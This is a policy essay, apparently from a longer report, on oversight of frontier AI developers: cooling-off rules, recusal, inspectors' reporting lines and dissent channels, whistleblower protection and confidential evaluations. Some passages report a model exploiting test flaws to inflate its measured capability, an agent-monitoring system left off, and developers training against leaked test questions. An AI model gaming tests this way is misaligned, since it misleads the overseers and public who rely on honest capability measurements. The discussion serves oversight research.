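US ethics rules already offer a milder remedy. They generally keep an official out of specific matters involving an employer he left within the past year, unless the agency authorises him to take part. This works well for an ordinary tester, whom a colleague can replace, but it is awkward for a director. The centre deals with only a few major developers, so a director who can't work on matters involving one of them misses a large part of the job.

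### Moves from overseers to developers

In the best-known move in the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. The institute had signed its testing agreement with Anthropic while she ran it. Nobody has produced evidence that she favoured the company, and the institute signed its agreement with OpenAI at the same time. Her case mainly shows how quickly an overseer can join a company she used to oversee.

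In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that one evaluator had been discussing a job with the company, Bak-Coleman reports. The AEF-1 checklist still recorded no conflict under employment, because that category covers only evaluators who work for the company while assessing it.

The job talks matter more because much of the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. When evidence is ambiguous, an evaluator who wants a job can honestly choose the reading that suits her future employer, which is much harder when a model has plainly failed a test. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check whether the evaluator's view made a difference.

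METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks, and the evaluator had colleagues who could challenge their judgment. There is no sign that the talks changed the result. But METR's refusal of developers' fees does not prevent conflicts of interest that arise from its employees' career plans.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

A former overseer can also damage oversight by revealing how it works. The clearest case involved the accounting firm KPMG and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed US companies. Each year the board chooses a sample of a firm's audits to examine, and it keeps the choice secret until shortly before the inspection so that the firm has to do every audit properly.

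KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections. In 2015 it hired a member of the board's inspection staff, who brought confidential material, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another former board employee at the firm then helped it obtain later lists from a contact who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to review the selected audits again before inspectors saw them. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over staff cheating in internal training exams.

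For an AI company, the equivalent would be a list of the transcripts an inspector planned to sample or, worse, a set of secret test questions. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them well, which would make the model look safer without being safer. An evaluator who had helped write the tests would remember much of this information even if she took no documents with her.

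A year's wait before joining KPMG would have made the first list useless, because the inspections would have been over. It would not have stopped the later leaks, which came from someone still working at the board. The board could have made those leaks harder by letting fewer people see the complete list and choosing part of the sample at the last minute. An AI overseer could likewise limit who sees its full set of test questions, choose some of them at the last minute, and replace the questions whenever someone who knows them leaves for a developer.

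### What cooling-off rules forbid

Some cooling-off rules bar a person from taking a job, while others allow the job but restrict what the person can do in it.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it restricts | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban for senior bank examiners | Examiners with lead responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months | Taking pay from that bank | One year |
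| General US law, senior officials | Senior staff of federal agencies | Contacting their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf | One year |
| General US law, particular matters | Any federal official who worked substantially on a matter, such as a contract or a case | Representing others before the government on that matter | Permanently |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Ministers, and civil servants whose new job raises a concern | Taking up a job without approval, which can come with a delay or a ban on lobbying | Up to two years |

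Congress created the bank examiner rule in 2004, after the examiner responsible for Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. It is the closest model for resident AI inspectors because it applies to the specific company a person oversaw. The UK rules depend more on case-by-case judgement. In October 2025 the British government closed the advisory committee that had vetted the most senior cases and gave its work to the Civil Service Commission and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards.

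Cooling-off periods under general US law are much weaker than the name suggests. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally appear before the agency for a year. The watchdog group POGO pointed out that he could still give colleagues valuable advice "behind the scenes". Lower-ranking staff also have considerable freedom under the rules. According to Chicago Booth, former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years of their intent to represent companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving.

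A ban on lobbying makes sense if a company hires a former regulator for her contacts. But a frontier developer may need someone who knows how the US testing centre designs its tests more than it needs an introduction to the centre. That person would do all her useful work inside the company, where the ban doesn't apply.

These laws cover government officials, but most overseers now working inside AI companies are private evaluators. METR could ask its staff to promise not to join a developer for a year after assessing it, but METR is based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job. A promise by the developer not to hire them might raise problems under competition law. Legislators could solve this by writing the restriction into a statute, as Congress did for bank examiners. Without such a statute, evaluators have to rely on disclosure,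 taking people off sensitive work, and developers' restraint in hiring.

### What a ban would cost

The usual objection to a strict cooling-off rule is that it would drive away the people an overseer most needs. Sheila Bair, who chaired the US deposit insurer during the financial crisis, wants a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated. PBS reports that Lucca, Seru and Trebbi disagree with her about the importance of the revolving door. Their data show that the best-educated bank regulators already leave soonest. Of those who started in 1988, 88% spent three or more years in regulation, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The researchers warn in Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* that limits on moving could make this worse.

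Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism, but they are also cautious about cooling-off periods, because a ban might put talented people off joining the patent office, and the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them. The patent office loses many examiners over a fairly modest difference in pay. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent agent in a big city can expect $100,000 or more and a newly qualified patent attorney up to $160,000.

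The pay gap in AI is far greater. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, while senior researchers at frontier developers commonly earn several times that, much of it in shares. A researcher who takes a government post already gives up a lot of money, and a ban on joining a developer afterwards would prolong that loss.

A one-year cooling-off period does more to protect secrets than to remove an inspector's motive for leniency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she could earn $400,000 a year more at the developer she oversees. If she looks five years ahead, the job is worth an extra $2 million to her. A one-year ban reduces this by only a fifth, to $1.6 million, if the company will wait for her. If it won't, the ban removes much more of the motive. Many offers probably would lapse, because AI changes quickly enough that knowledge of tests and systems loses much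 of its value within a year.

The cost of a ban to an honest inspector depends on how many companies it covers. If it covers only the developer she inspected, she can join a rival the next day and lose little. The patent study suggests she might then be lenient to rivals as well, but she has no power over companies she doesn't inspect. A member of a visiting team who inspects every developer couldn't work for any of them, and would lose the full $400,000. Governments would need to pay these inspectors more or settle for a weaker rule.

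A one-year ban on inspectors joining a company they have inspected seems worthwhile. A lifetime ban on joining any developer would leave overseers recruiting mainly people the developers don't want.

### Paying people to wait

Governments could soften the ban by keeping departing inspectors on the payroll until it ends, which British employers call gardening leave. Suppose a government has 20 inspectors, a quarter of them leave each year, and each costs $250,000 a year to employ. Giving each departing inspector a year of paid leave would cost $1.25 million a year, about an eighth of the US testing centre's annual budget. That is a lot for the centre, but very small compared with what governments would spend on a serious inspection scheme.

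Paid leave wouldn't cover the inspector's $400,000 shortfall, and voters may dislike paying people to stay at home. An overseer could make better use of the time by having departing staff train their successors or test models that are already on sale. These staff should lose access to confidential plans on the day they announce their departure, because the leave would otherwise be ineffective.

Paid leave would suit private evaluators too, since it can be voluntary. METR could offer a departing evaluator several months' pay on condition that she not work for a developer during that time. She could give up the pay and join one sooner, but many people would probably accept the offer.

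### Recusal and disclosure

Recusal means stepping aside from decisions about a company. US law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. METR and other private evaluators could similarly require staff to stop assessing a developer the day they begin job talks with it.

Requiring inspectors to declare job talks and step aside can miss bias that begins long before any talks. Patent examiners were lenient to firms that never hired them, and probably to some they never spoke to. A developer could also abuse the rule by approaching its most troublesome inspector about a job so that she has to step aside. Recusal should therefore start when the inspector responds with interest, and developers should promise not to approach evaluators while they are on site. In a small team, a recused inspector may be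 hard to replace, so the organisation needs a substitute who already has clearance to see the material.

Disclosing job talks is less burdensome than a cooling-off period and drives nobody away. But if the public learns about the talks only from the final report, any effect on the evaluation has already happened. An evaluator should therefore tell her manager at once, so that a colleague with no such plans can repeat her most important judgements. The final report can then say who was in talks, when the talks began and which parts of the work that person did, since readers can't do much with only the fact that somebody was looking for a job.

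Past jobs need to be disclosed too. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Four years is a long time in AI, and a rule covering that period would apply to a large share of current evaluators. That is acceptable for a disclosure rule but much too long for a ban.

### Shares in the company

Former employees of AI companies often own shares in them, which creates a more concrete conflict of interest than loyalty does. Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same rule should cover shares in that company's competitors, because an evaluator who owns part of OpenAI could profit from a damaging report on Anthropic. It should also cover shares promised in a job offer. These could be especially valuable at a company about to go public, when a reassuring report might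 raise the share price.

Selling the shares removes the conflict, but a former employee of a successful developer may have most of her wealth in them. If the company isn't publicly traded, she may be able to sell only when it arranges a sale. Selling may also bring a large tax bill. The US government can let its officials postpone the tax when they have to sell assets to avoid a conflict, but employees of a nonprofit such as METR don't get this relief. Legislators could extend it to them cheaply. Until she can sell, she could still help assess companies in which she has no stake, provided they don't compete closely with the one whose shares she owns.

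### Borrowing experts for a short time

An overseer that can't afford to hire experts permanently may be able to bring them in on secondment, where they work for the overseer for a fixed period while their employer keeps their job open. Universities are a good source, because an academic who expects to return to her laboratory has less reason to please a developer, unless that developer funds the laboratory.

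A secondment from a developer is much riskier. An engineer on loan from Google DeepMind knows she will return to a company that the overseer may be testing. She would be poorly placed to judge Google DeepMind, and its rivals would object to her seeing their systems. She could still teach inspectors how large training runs work, build software for them or help write general standards that others then review. The overseer should pay her salary during the loan and keep her away from its inspection plans, since she will take what she learns back to her employer.

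## To whom should government inspectors report, and how can they dissent?

Before an inspector's finding becomes official, a team leader normally edits it, a manager approves it, lawyers check it and sometimes a political appointee signs it. Anyone in this reporting line can delay the finding, reword it or leave it out. They may do so to spare the company, to please the government or because the inspector has made a mistake, and from outside the agency all three look like ordinary editing.

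If four people review a draft in turn, and each has a 90% chance of leaving an accurate but awkward finding intact, the finding has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving all four reviews. With two reviewers, the chance is 81%. A shorter reporting line therefore helps, but it also catches fewer honest mistakes and does little against one determined superior. Carmen Segarra says pressure from her own superiors at the New York Fed was enough to keep a finding from getting through intact. The reviewers' motives therefore matter more than their number.

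### The American centre's extra superiors

The US testing centre CAISSI formally reports through the National Institute of Standards and Technology to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but by the autumn of 2026 the arrangement had become more complicated. In the spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

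On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) cited two former officials who described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear how far the October plan went. An informal line is arguably worse than a formal one, because a spoken request to drop a finding leaves no document that could leak or that Congress could demand.

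Critics told the Associated Press they feared the administration would politicise the centre's work, and that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects that the administration's framing of model safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers and civil rights.

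The move could also make some of the centre's correspondence unavailable to the public. The national cyber director only advises the president and has no legal powers of his own. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National* explained in 2021 that this exempts his office from freedom-of-information requests and limits what Congress can demand from it. The Office of Science and Technology Policy does answer such requests. A journalist's chance of seeing an email about a softened finding could therefore depend on which office received it.

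There is a reasonable case for the move, though, because a finding that never reaches anyone able to act on it is as useless as a softened one. The centre employs some of the best technical people in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to them, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July. That month the White House launched a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government, but left the centre out. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Others told the Associated Press that being nearer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

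The White House can read the centre's findings without managing the people who write them. The centre could send each report to Lutnick and the White House at the same time, so neither could change the text before the other saw it. That would give the centre most of the influence it would have if it reported to the White House.

Experts who work close to a president are also easy to remove. In January 2025 the incoming national security adviser told about 160 career officials on loan to the National Security Council to work from home while he reviewed who supported the president's agenda, according to The Independent's *White House sidelines staffers detailed to National Security Council*. Cairncross lost his job in November 2026. A person familiar with the decision said Trump thought he lacked the credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After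 Tech Outages*. He had sometimes clashed with tech industry officials and with colleagues over how to increase oversight of AI developers, but there is no evidence that he was removed for this. His temporary replacement, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence and chair of the White House Super Intelligence Force, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

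### A centre without a director

The centre had nobody whose main job was to resist any of this. Chris Fall, who took over after the administration removed Collin Burns in April, resigned in July after three months, and NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, has been acting director since then. A permanent director can take a dispute over a finding to the secretary and threaten to resign over it. Raman presumably has less time for individual findings because he also runs the institute, although his other job may make him harder to intimidate. In August members of Congress started asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and an acting director is not in a strong position to answer them.

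Political pressure can also work against the companies. In June the government used export controls to block Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, citing national security. Lutnick lifted the block almost three weeks later, saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among the president's advisers, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the block, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but the tests appear to have had little influence.

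The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The order may still have been justified, since Mythos was unusually good at cyberattacks, but outsiders have no published test results to judge it by. In such a dispute, an inspector could come under pressure to make a company look more dangerous than it is. She would need as much protection for finding a disfavoured company's model acceptable as for finding against a favoured company. Capture can therefore lead to undue harshness as well as leniency, and a reporting line should guard against both.

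### The British institute inside its ministry

The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose job includes helping the British AI industry grow. The institute has no regulatory powers, and no law guarantees its independence.

The British institute and the American centre differ in how their governments treat them. On 1 December the British institute published results showing that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and that the institute called its findings a minimum estimate. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their latest models listed several vulnerabilities that the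 British institute had found and none that the American centre had found. The British institute had more than three times as many staff, which explains some of the difference.

The British institute also has more ways to report its findings. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, so a finding that one official ignores can still reach another. The drawback is that an adviser who sees the prime minister regularly will know which findings he would rather not hear.

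It is too early to credit British institutions for this. A damning result about an American company would harm a British minister much less than an American one, and a minister could lawfully tell the institute to stop publishing at any time. British civil servants have some protection in the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. An official who thinks a superior has asked her to break the code can complain inside the department and then to the Civil Service Commission. Parliament is a weaker route, because civil servants speak for their ministers when they appear before its committees.

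### How a nuclear inspector can object

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has had formal dissent channels for decades. It uses one before it issues a document and another afterwards.

The non-concurrence process applies to drafts. An NRC document such as an inspection report usually needs the agreement, or concurrence, of several employees. Any of them, or anyone who helped write the document, can refuse to agree and give reasons on a form. The employee's supervisor comments, the person responsible for the draft replies, and the manager who signs the document decides whether to change it, with no appeal. The NRC can still issue the document unchanged, but the form stays in its records, and the employee can ask the NRC to make it public.

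A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. It works like this:

1. An employee or contractor who has tried to settle the matter informally files a written opinion.
2. A programme manager checks that it qualifies. The dispute has to concern the agency's work and not, for example, the employee's pay.
3. The head of the relevant office or region appoints a small panel, which normally includes someone from a list that the employee suggested.
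4. The panel interviews people, studies the documents and recommends an answer.
5. The head of the office decides and replies in writing.
6. The employee can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official.
7. The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome, and the employee can ask it to release the whole file.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, took this route in July 2013. Scientists had identified a new earthquake fault near the plant in 2008. Peck argued in his opinion that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner proved that it complied. The agency replied that the plant was safe because engineers had already analysed it for stronger shaking from another fault. The head of the reactor office ruled against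 Peck in May 2014. His opinion reached the press that August, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September.

Peck got a panel, written reasons, an appeal and eventually publication, far more than Segarra got. He may have been wrong about the earthquakes. But the process took 14 months, during which the plant kept running, and the official who first ruled on his opinion led the office whose position Peck was disputing. Someone with no stake in the earlier decision would have been a more convincing judge.

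Few people use the procedure. Peck's opinion was numbered the second of 2013, in an agency with more than 3,000 employees. Non-concurrences are more common because they are quicker and less confrontational. Renée Pedersen, who managed both procedures for the NRC, studied reprisals in 2018. She reported that employees who had spoken up described poorer appraisals and lost opportunities, and that fear of the same treatment kept others quiet. These were the employees' own accounts, and a weak appraisal can have other causes. But employees deciding whether to object act on what they have heard happened to others, even if no one can prove it.

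### Diplomats and inspectors general

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many of its staff opposed the Vietnam War. Diplomats can send messages to the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state and must acknowledge each message and arrange a considered reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. Superiors may not block a message or punish its author.

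In July 2021, 23 people at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said that he had read and answered the message. Kabul fell in mid-August. The House Foreign Affairs Committee spent much of the next two years trying to get the message, and the department let members read it in 2023 only after the committee's chairman threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. The department argued that diplomats would be less frank if they expected Congress to read their dissents. That argument is fair for policy advice but weaker for inspectors, whose job is to establish facts for the public's benefit.

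The ban on reprisals has also come under strain. When around 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". No rule can stop employees from concluding, after a statement like that, that dissent could endanger their jobs.

Inspectors general offer a route outside the chain of command. Most large US departments have one, who employs investigators and must report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head of the department must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The Commerce Department's inspector general could look into pressure on the testing centre's staff. But the White House has no inspector general, so if the pressure came from there, the investigation could examine only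 the Commerce Department's part in it.

Inspectors general depend on the president too. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

If every internal route fails, an inspector can take her evidence to Congress or another outside body and rely on whistleblower law, though its protection is uneven for people who oversee AI companies.

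| Person | Protection in the United States as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government tester or inspector | The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal civil servants but not the intelligence agencies |
| Evaluator working under a government contract | A separate law for contractors' employees |
| Employee of a developer | No federal law written for AI; some state laws, most of which cover only reports of lawbreaking |
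| Embedded evaluator whose employer takes no payment from developers, such as METR's staff | Unclear |

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose, among other things, a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. A 2012 amendment added some protection for employees who reveal that technical information has been censored. Both provisions would help a government tester whose superiors had suppressed a finding that a model was dangerous.

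However, the law is harder on people whose main job is to investigate and report wrongdoing, a group that probably includes inspectors. Other federal whistleblowers need only show that their disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the agency's action against them. Some decisions have demanded proof of actual retaliation when the disclosure was "duty speech", meaning that the employee made it as part of their ordinary work. A superior's motive is very hard to prove when the superior can point to a reorganisation or a tight budget. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, calls the duty-speech decisions misguided and says that his new bill would apply the easier test to everyone.

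A bill that the Senate took up in 2026, recorded in the Congressional Record, would also strengthen contractors' protections by covering retaliation that a federal employee orders. This would matter to a private evaluator if an agency quietly told her employer to take her off a case.

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover people on the company's side. He introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Like the 1989 Act, it would cover warnings of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law, which matters for AI because many of the worst risks are not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compares it favourably with California's SB 53, which protects safety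 disclosures only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The bill has wide support but has not become law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups asking the committee's chairman to back it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

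Even if the bill passed, it might not cover embedded evaluators. Legal 500 says it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. A METR researcher inside Anthropic is not an Anthropic employee, and METR takes no payment from developers, so a court might not count her as a contractor either. She also isn't a federal employee under the 1989 Act. The simplest solution would be for Congress to name evaluators in the bill and list the specific ways someone could punish them, such as cancelling their access or asking METR to send somebody else.

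### A reporting line for AI inspectors

Congress may have to settle these questions soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator of frontier AI inside the Commerce Department. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would embed government evaluators in the companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. One politician, the secretary, would then receive the inspectors' findings, decide whether a model can launch, and be responsible for the growth of American business.

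The usual alternative is an agency outside the president's control. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the Federal Reserve as a model for protecting safety teams inside AI companies. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can't dismiss them without cause, and the Fed funds itself from the interest on government securities. Caputo notes that US law has trended against such protections since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, so Congress might not be able to copy them.

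More importantly, the protections didn't help the Fed's own examiners. Beim's interviews and Segarra's recordings both come from the New York Fed, part of a system about as well insulated from politicians as any US regulator, and both describe managers who weakened findings. Insulating an agency from the president protects its leaders, but inspectors also need protection from those leaders. The following five rules would help them wherever Congress puts the agency.

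1. Her supervisor doesn't manage the relationship with the company. Someone else should negotiate desks, passwords and schedules, because a person who spends the morning asking the company for a favour will find it awkward to approve a harsh finding in the afternoon. The NRC does something similar. Its resident inspectors report to regional offices, and a headquarters office handles the plants' licences.

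2. Nobody can change a written finding without leaving a trace. She files her finding in a system that keeps every version. Superiors can comment on it or replace it, but the original stays on file beside the name of whoever changed it and the reason.

3. Her superiors have a deadline for replying. If they don't reply within, say, 15 working days, the finding stands as she wrote it. Managers can often bury a finding by never deciding on it, and this rule makes delay work in the inspector's favour.

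4. Disputed findings go to the legislature. The law should name the committees that receive them, since Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own territory. Members of both parties should receive each finding on the same day. Democrats will control both chambers from January under a Republican president, and they have promised plenty of investigations. An inspector whose findings only one party uses will soon look like a member of it.

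5. Staff with security clearances keep them while a dispute is open. An agency can end an inspector's usefulness without firing her by suspending her access to secret material, and US courts have been very reluctant to second-guess such decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988. A presidential directive of 2012 already forbids using clearances to punish whistleblowers, but a president can withdraw a directive. Congress could require another agency to approve any suspension during a dispute. The company should likewise need the agency's written consent before it bars an inspector from the building.

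The rules have drawbacks. Inspectors may write more cautiously if they know that every draft is permanent, and a plainly wrong first draft could embarrass a company. Legislators also leak information. Sending legislators the disputed findings without trade secrets, and keeping early drafts confidential unless a dispute arises, would reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

### One disputed finding

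Suppose a government inspector at an AI company discovers that the automated system monitoring the company's internal AI agents was switched off for 19 days, although the company had told the government that it ran continuously. She rates the failure "serious". The company is due to launch a model in two months.

| Day | What happens | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inspector files her finding. | Version one: 19 days, serious |
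| 4 | The company checks the facts and shows that a backup system covered 8 of the days. She accepts this. | Version two: 11 days, serious |
| 9 | Her supervisor lowers the rating to "minor" because no agent did any harm. | Version three, with the supervisor's name and reason |
| 10 | The inspector files a dissent. | Her argument that luck is no safeguard |
| 25 | A panel of three, one of them from her list, backs her by two votes to one. | The panel's report and the minority view |
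| 30 | The head of the agency overrules the panel and keeps "minor". | The head's name and reason |
| 35 | The full file goes to the committees and the inspector general. | Copies outside the agency |

The inspector loses, since the official rating is "minor". But the company's correction on day 4 improved the finding, as review should, and by day 35 legislators know about the 11 days and have almost four weeks to ask questions before the launch. In an agency without these rules, the supervisor's edit on day 9 would probably have been final, and the committees would have received either a report of a minor lapse or no report.

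The same file would protect the company if the political pressure were against it. Suppose the agency's head, pushed by a White House at odds with the company, had raised the rating to "critical" to justify blocking the launch. The inspector could dissent from that too, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to ask for the record.

Thirty-five days would be quick by the NRC's standards but slow for AI, where a company may launch a model or retrain it several times in that period. An inspector who believes the danger is immediate should be able to demand an answer within three days. Inspectors would probably use this power too often at first, and the agency would have to tolerate some false alarms.

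### If hardly anyone uses the channel

People who have watched dissent channels in use tend to be unimpressed. Few employees file, most of those who do are unsuccessful, and some say they suffered for it afterwards. Peck's plant stayed open, and the Kabul message didn't change the withdrawal date. A formal channel can even help managers, who can say they have listened and would rather have a complaint filed internally than reported in the press.

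A low number of dissents is harder to interpret than it looks, because the channel can also work as a deterrent. Let G be what a supervisor gains by softening a finding, such as a quiet life or a grateful minister. Let d be the chance that the inspector then files a dissent, and X what a recorded dissent costs the supervisor. Softening the finding pays only if

G > dX

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor gains 2 (G) from softening a finding and loses 10 (X) if an inspector dissents. If inspectors would dissent 30% of the time, the supervisor's expected loss from softening is 3, which exceeds the gain, so the supervisor leaves the findings alone and no one needs to dissent. If inspectors are afraid and would dissent only 5% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.5. The supervisor then softens every awkward finding, and inspectors file about one dissent for every 20 softened findings.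 If inspectors would never dissent, the supervisor still softens every awkward finding, but no dissents are filed. A record of zero dissents can therefore mean either that inspectors are willing to dissent or that they are too afraid to.

The traced drafts would help tell these agencies apart. In the healthy agency, ratings rarely change between the inspector's first version and the published one, except where the company has corrected a fact. In the frightened agency, ratings often fall between the two versions and nobody objects. An inspector general could check a random sample of drafts each year, ask inspectors anonymously whether they had wanted to object, and compare the later pay and postings of inspectors who objected with those of their colleagues.

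The objection that superiors ignore dissents is stronger. No procedure can make the head of an agency change his mind, and X in the formula is close to zero if nobody outside the agency reads the file. The NRC's appeal ends with the agency's executive director, and the State Department's channel ends with the secretary whose policy is in dispute. A deadline and a copy to legislators therefore matter more than another layer of internal appeal. They raise X even when the inspector loses, because after an accident the person who overruled her may have to explain that decision to a committee that already has the file.

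## What can the public learn when access is confidential?

When a dissent reaches a congressional committee, a few dozen legislators see it. The public learns about it only if someone is allowed to publish it, and most of what overseers see inside AI companies is confidential.

Companies tell an overseer more when they trust her to keep it confidential. An engineer who expects to be quoted in a newspaper will choose his words carefully or let a lawyer choose them. Keeping everything the overseer learns confidential also protects trade secrets, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether the company is safe or whether the overseer is idle or captured.

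Suppose a company shows an overseer 80% of its serious problems on the condition that she publish only 10% of what she sees. The public learns about 8% of the problems. If she could publish 90% of what she saw, the company might show her only 30%, and the public would learn about 27%. With these invented numbers, the public learns more under the open arrangement, but the overseer knows about far more problems under the confidential one and may get some of them fixed. Secrecy is easiest to defend when the overseer can force repairs, as a bank regulator can. Embedded evaluators at AI companies can't order anyone to do anything, so publication is most of the power they have.

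### What deserves to stay secret

Companies and overseers have fair reasons to withhold four kinds of information, though the reasons don't all last equally long:

- Trade secrets, such as a training method. A competitor could copy it, and the company would lose the advantage its research had bought. This matters less as rivals catch up.
- Security flaws. Attackers could use them, but only until the company fixes them.
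- Dangerous capabilities. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help the next person who tried, for as long as anyone can use the model.
- Personal data, such as users' conversations. The need to protect it never ends, but an evaluator can usually take out the names without weakening the finding.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, makes the companies' case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. It also warns, reasonably, that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get round them. But the "minimum necessary" is hard to set in advance, because an evaluator often doesn't know what she needs until she has looked around.

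Trade secrets are the hardest to handle because they can be the facts that determine how risky a model is. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Model architecture is the obvious example, and Anthropic withholds it even from METR.

Readers also need more than a bare result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR tested GPT-5.4 on tasks of different lengths. At first, the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours, so anyone who saw only the first figure would have been misled.

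OpenAI wants evaluation reports to explain which claim they test, what system and how much computing power the evaluators used, and how they checked for distortions in the results. But it makes all of this "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception that could cover almost anything on the list.

### What the companies sought in October

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

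Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It kept a right to approve reports only for new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

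Neither reply is a full denial. Anthropic's is compatible with some discussions having fit the description, and a broad right to redact can give a company much of the same control as a right to approve. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but customers don't rely on ordinary suppliers to warn the public. The story relies on anonymous accounts of talks that were changing daily, so the terms the companies later agreed to are better evidence of the outcome.

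OpenAI's recent practice also fell short of what it described as standard. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test its monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary too, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future.

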